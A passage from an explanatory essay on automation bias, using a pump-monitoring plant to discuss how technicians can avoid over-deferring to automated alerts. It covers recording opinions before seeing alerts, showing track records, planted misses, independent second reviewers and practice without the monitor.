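The philosophers also object that strong automation bias can undermine a person's autonomy, whatever its effect on accuracy. A radiologist who believes a nodule is suspicious but discharges the patient because the system calls it benign acts against his own judgement. If he keeps deferring after repeated errors, he may have stopped revising his beliefs in response to evidence. They add that institutions can cause this by making it hard to disagree or by leaving people too little practice to trust themselves.

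Their moral argument is that organisations keep people in dangerous decisions so that someone will weigh the reasons in each case and answer for the result. They argue that a person who ignores contrary evidence because the system is usually reliable has not done that, even if he formally approved the decision.

Jovchevski and colleagues dispute the argument that deferring is rational for someone who is less sure of himself than of the system. In their example, a loan officer knows that a scoring system's data include too few applicants with irregular incomes, but he accepts its high-risk rating of such an applicant because the system has usually been right. They regard his decision as biased even if he had little confidence in his own assessment.

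The example is persuasive because the officer knows that the system's record is a poor guide to this applicant. In the pump example, after a strong alert, there is still a 33 per cent chance of a fault even when the technician gives the all-clear. If he lets the crew open the pump although he thinks it is fine, he has a good reason and is not neglecting his duty. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system clearly outperforms people at a task they can't check. A technician's duty is better understood as checking whether the monitor's record applies to this pump and reporting any fact the monitor lacks.

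### Recording a view before seeing the alert

People defer more to advice they see before making up their own minds. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that this effect occurred among physicians as well as laypeople, and was particularly strong when physicians saw a language model's explanation first. A plant should therefore ask technicians for their opinion before showing them the monitor's output.

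A technician who has recorded an opinion may still abandon it when he should keep it. In a cooperation game by Klingbeil and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, players first judged from another player's past choices whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, but 44 per cent did after receiving advice to do so that was labelled as AI. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. The software should therefore lock the technician's first opinion before it reveals the alert, and store any later opinion separately.

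Asking a technician to check a pump suggests to him that something may be wrong with it. To weaken that hint, the plant can hide the score and the suspected fault, and mix the alerts with random checks. Under the alert budget, he would visit four flagged pumps and five random ones each week. A pump on his list would then have about a 15 per cent chance of a fault, compared with 32.5 per cent if he knew that the monitor had flagged it. Alerts for fast or dangerous faults should skip this procedure, because hiding information could delay the response.

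### Showing the alert's track record

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether on-screen cues could make people check AI advice more carefully. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The rating was an average from three language models of different families.

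This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the group that saw only the recommendations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is encouraging, but the true effect could be quite small. The trial has also been reported only in a preprint, and it tested the cues together, so it's unclear whether the track record would have helped without the traffic light. Physicians can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which recommendation is wrong, so the rating for each case may account for most of the improvement.

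A plant could produce a similar rating with a second monitor of a different design. However, if both monitors make the same mistake, a green light could make the crew more confident in it.

Showing only the track record could also lead the crew to ignore useful alerts. A technician who reads that 14 per cent of alerts are right may decide that they aren't worth checking, although an inspection is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 3.3 per cent. The screen should show both figures. It should also show how much the absence of an alert lowers the odds of a fault, since the Danish physicians treated positive and negative results as equally informative. In the pump example, an alert multiplies the odds by 16, while the absence of one divides them by only about 5.

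### Explanations and contrary evidence

There is only poor evidence that explaining alerts helps reviewers judge them independently. An explanation can make a mistake seem understandable without helping people spot the next one. Jovchevski and colleagues report research in which explanations didn't consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes made them more likely to do so. In an older experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, people trusted an automated aid more after hearing why it might make errors, even though they knew it had made twice as many as they had.

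*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) also concludes that explanations made automation bias worse, in this case among people supervising small drones. Online participants correctly understood 23 per cent of the mission's status when a drone made a wrong decision, compared with 62.5 per cent when it made a right one. Five domain experts accepted a drone's mistaken report that a person was present. But these figures compare right and wrong decisions rather than people who did and didn't see explanations, so they are weak evidence that the explanations caused the errors.

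Jovchevski and colleagues advise showing people the evidence against a recommendation. This evidence may cast doubt on the data, such as a note that the pump's accelerometer has been dropping readings, or contradict the conclusion, such as a normal reading from a second accelerometer on the same housing. They also propose software that asks the user what else could explain the readings. Both ideas fit the causes of false alerts described earlier, and a technician can check the facts they bring up. But the case for both rests more on reasoning than on trials. Jovchevski and colleagues also acknowledge that people may learn to click through frequent prompts.

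Until better evidence exists, a plant can use the monitor's explanations mainly to direct the inspection. A technician who reads "high vibration in the band for inner-ring damage" knows what to measure, but a fluent paragraph about why the bearing is failing may only make him more confident before he has measured anything.

### Planted errors

Airport-security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert and measure their performance. A plant could similarly insert deliberate errors into its monitor's output. Experiments on automated monitoring suggest that this might help, because people notice failures better when a system's reliability varies than when it stays constant. Training has had less consistent results. In some research it reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, while training for student pilots did reduce errors of omission.

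The pump monitor already produces 495 false alerts a year, so planting misses would be more useful to the crew than adding false alerts. Engineers can fit a damaged bearing to a test pump, hide the monitor's alert for it and see whether anyone notices the damage. They should not hide real alerts from everyone, and an engineer has to know which machines are part of the test.

Recordings make a larger test possible. Technicians listen to damaged and healthy bearings, sometimes beside a screen that shows no alert and sometimes with no screen. If the screen lowers their hit rate on damaged bearings from 60 to 40 per cent, engineers would need about 100 judgements of damaged bearings under each condition to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Ten technicians could provide these by each judging ten damaged bearings under each condition. This calculation treats every judgement as independent,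 so the plant may need more if the technicians differ widely.

### A second reviewer and equal effort

A second person helps only if they judge separately. In flight-simulator studies by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, a second crew member didn't reduce automation bias, and teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had missed. Two technicians who look at the same alert together may also both follow it. The teacher experiment suggests that a colleague's conclusion can influence a reviewer too, so the second technician should see neither the alert nor the first technician's conclusion. The tie-breaking simulations described earlier provide better support for a second reviewer who works this way, although they didn't test plant crews.

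Accountability can also help, depending on what people are accountable for. Jovchevski and colleagues report experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which people made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy. Making them accountable for only one part of the task, tracking a target, did not have this benefit. A plant that judges technicians only by how quickly they close alerts could therefore encourage them to accept the monitor's conclusion without checking it.

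If the review form lets a technician accept an alert with one click but requires a page of justification to reject it, a busy technician will tend to accept it. The plant can ask for the same short entry in both cases. Reviewers may also follow the monitor to protect themselves. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, many respondents didn't consider risk scores particularly reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their professional risk.

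### Practice without the monitor

Bainbridge's argument supports practice without the alerts, but the colonoscopy studies don't show how much practice a technician needs or how soon he would lose skill without it. A plant can try it anyway without giving up the monitor's protection. For one week every two months, the technician can make his rounds without seeing the alerts while an engineer reads them and steps in if one is urgent. The technician writes down which pumps he would open, and they compare his list with the alerts at the end of the week.

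The crew can give him feedback by opening the pumps he and the monitor disagree about most, along with a few chosen at random. He will see only about two faults in an average week, so most of his practice in recognising damage has to come from recordings and test pumps.

The rounds won't prepare him for the emergencies Bainbridge had in mind. For those, the crew should rehearse a complete loss of the monitor, including starting the standby pump by hand and confirming its flow. They can do this during a planned shutdown, when a mistake won't leave the process without cooling.
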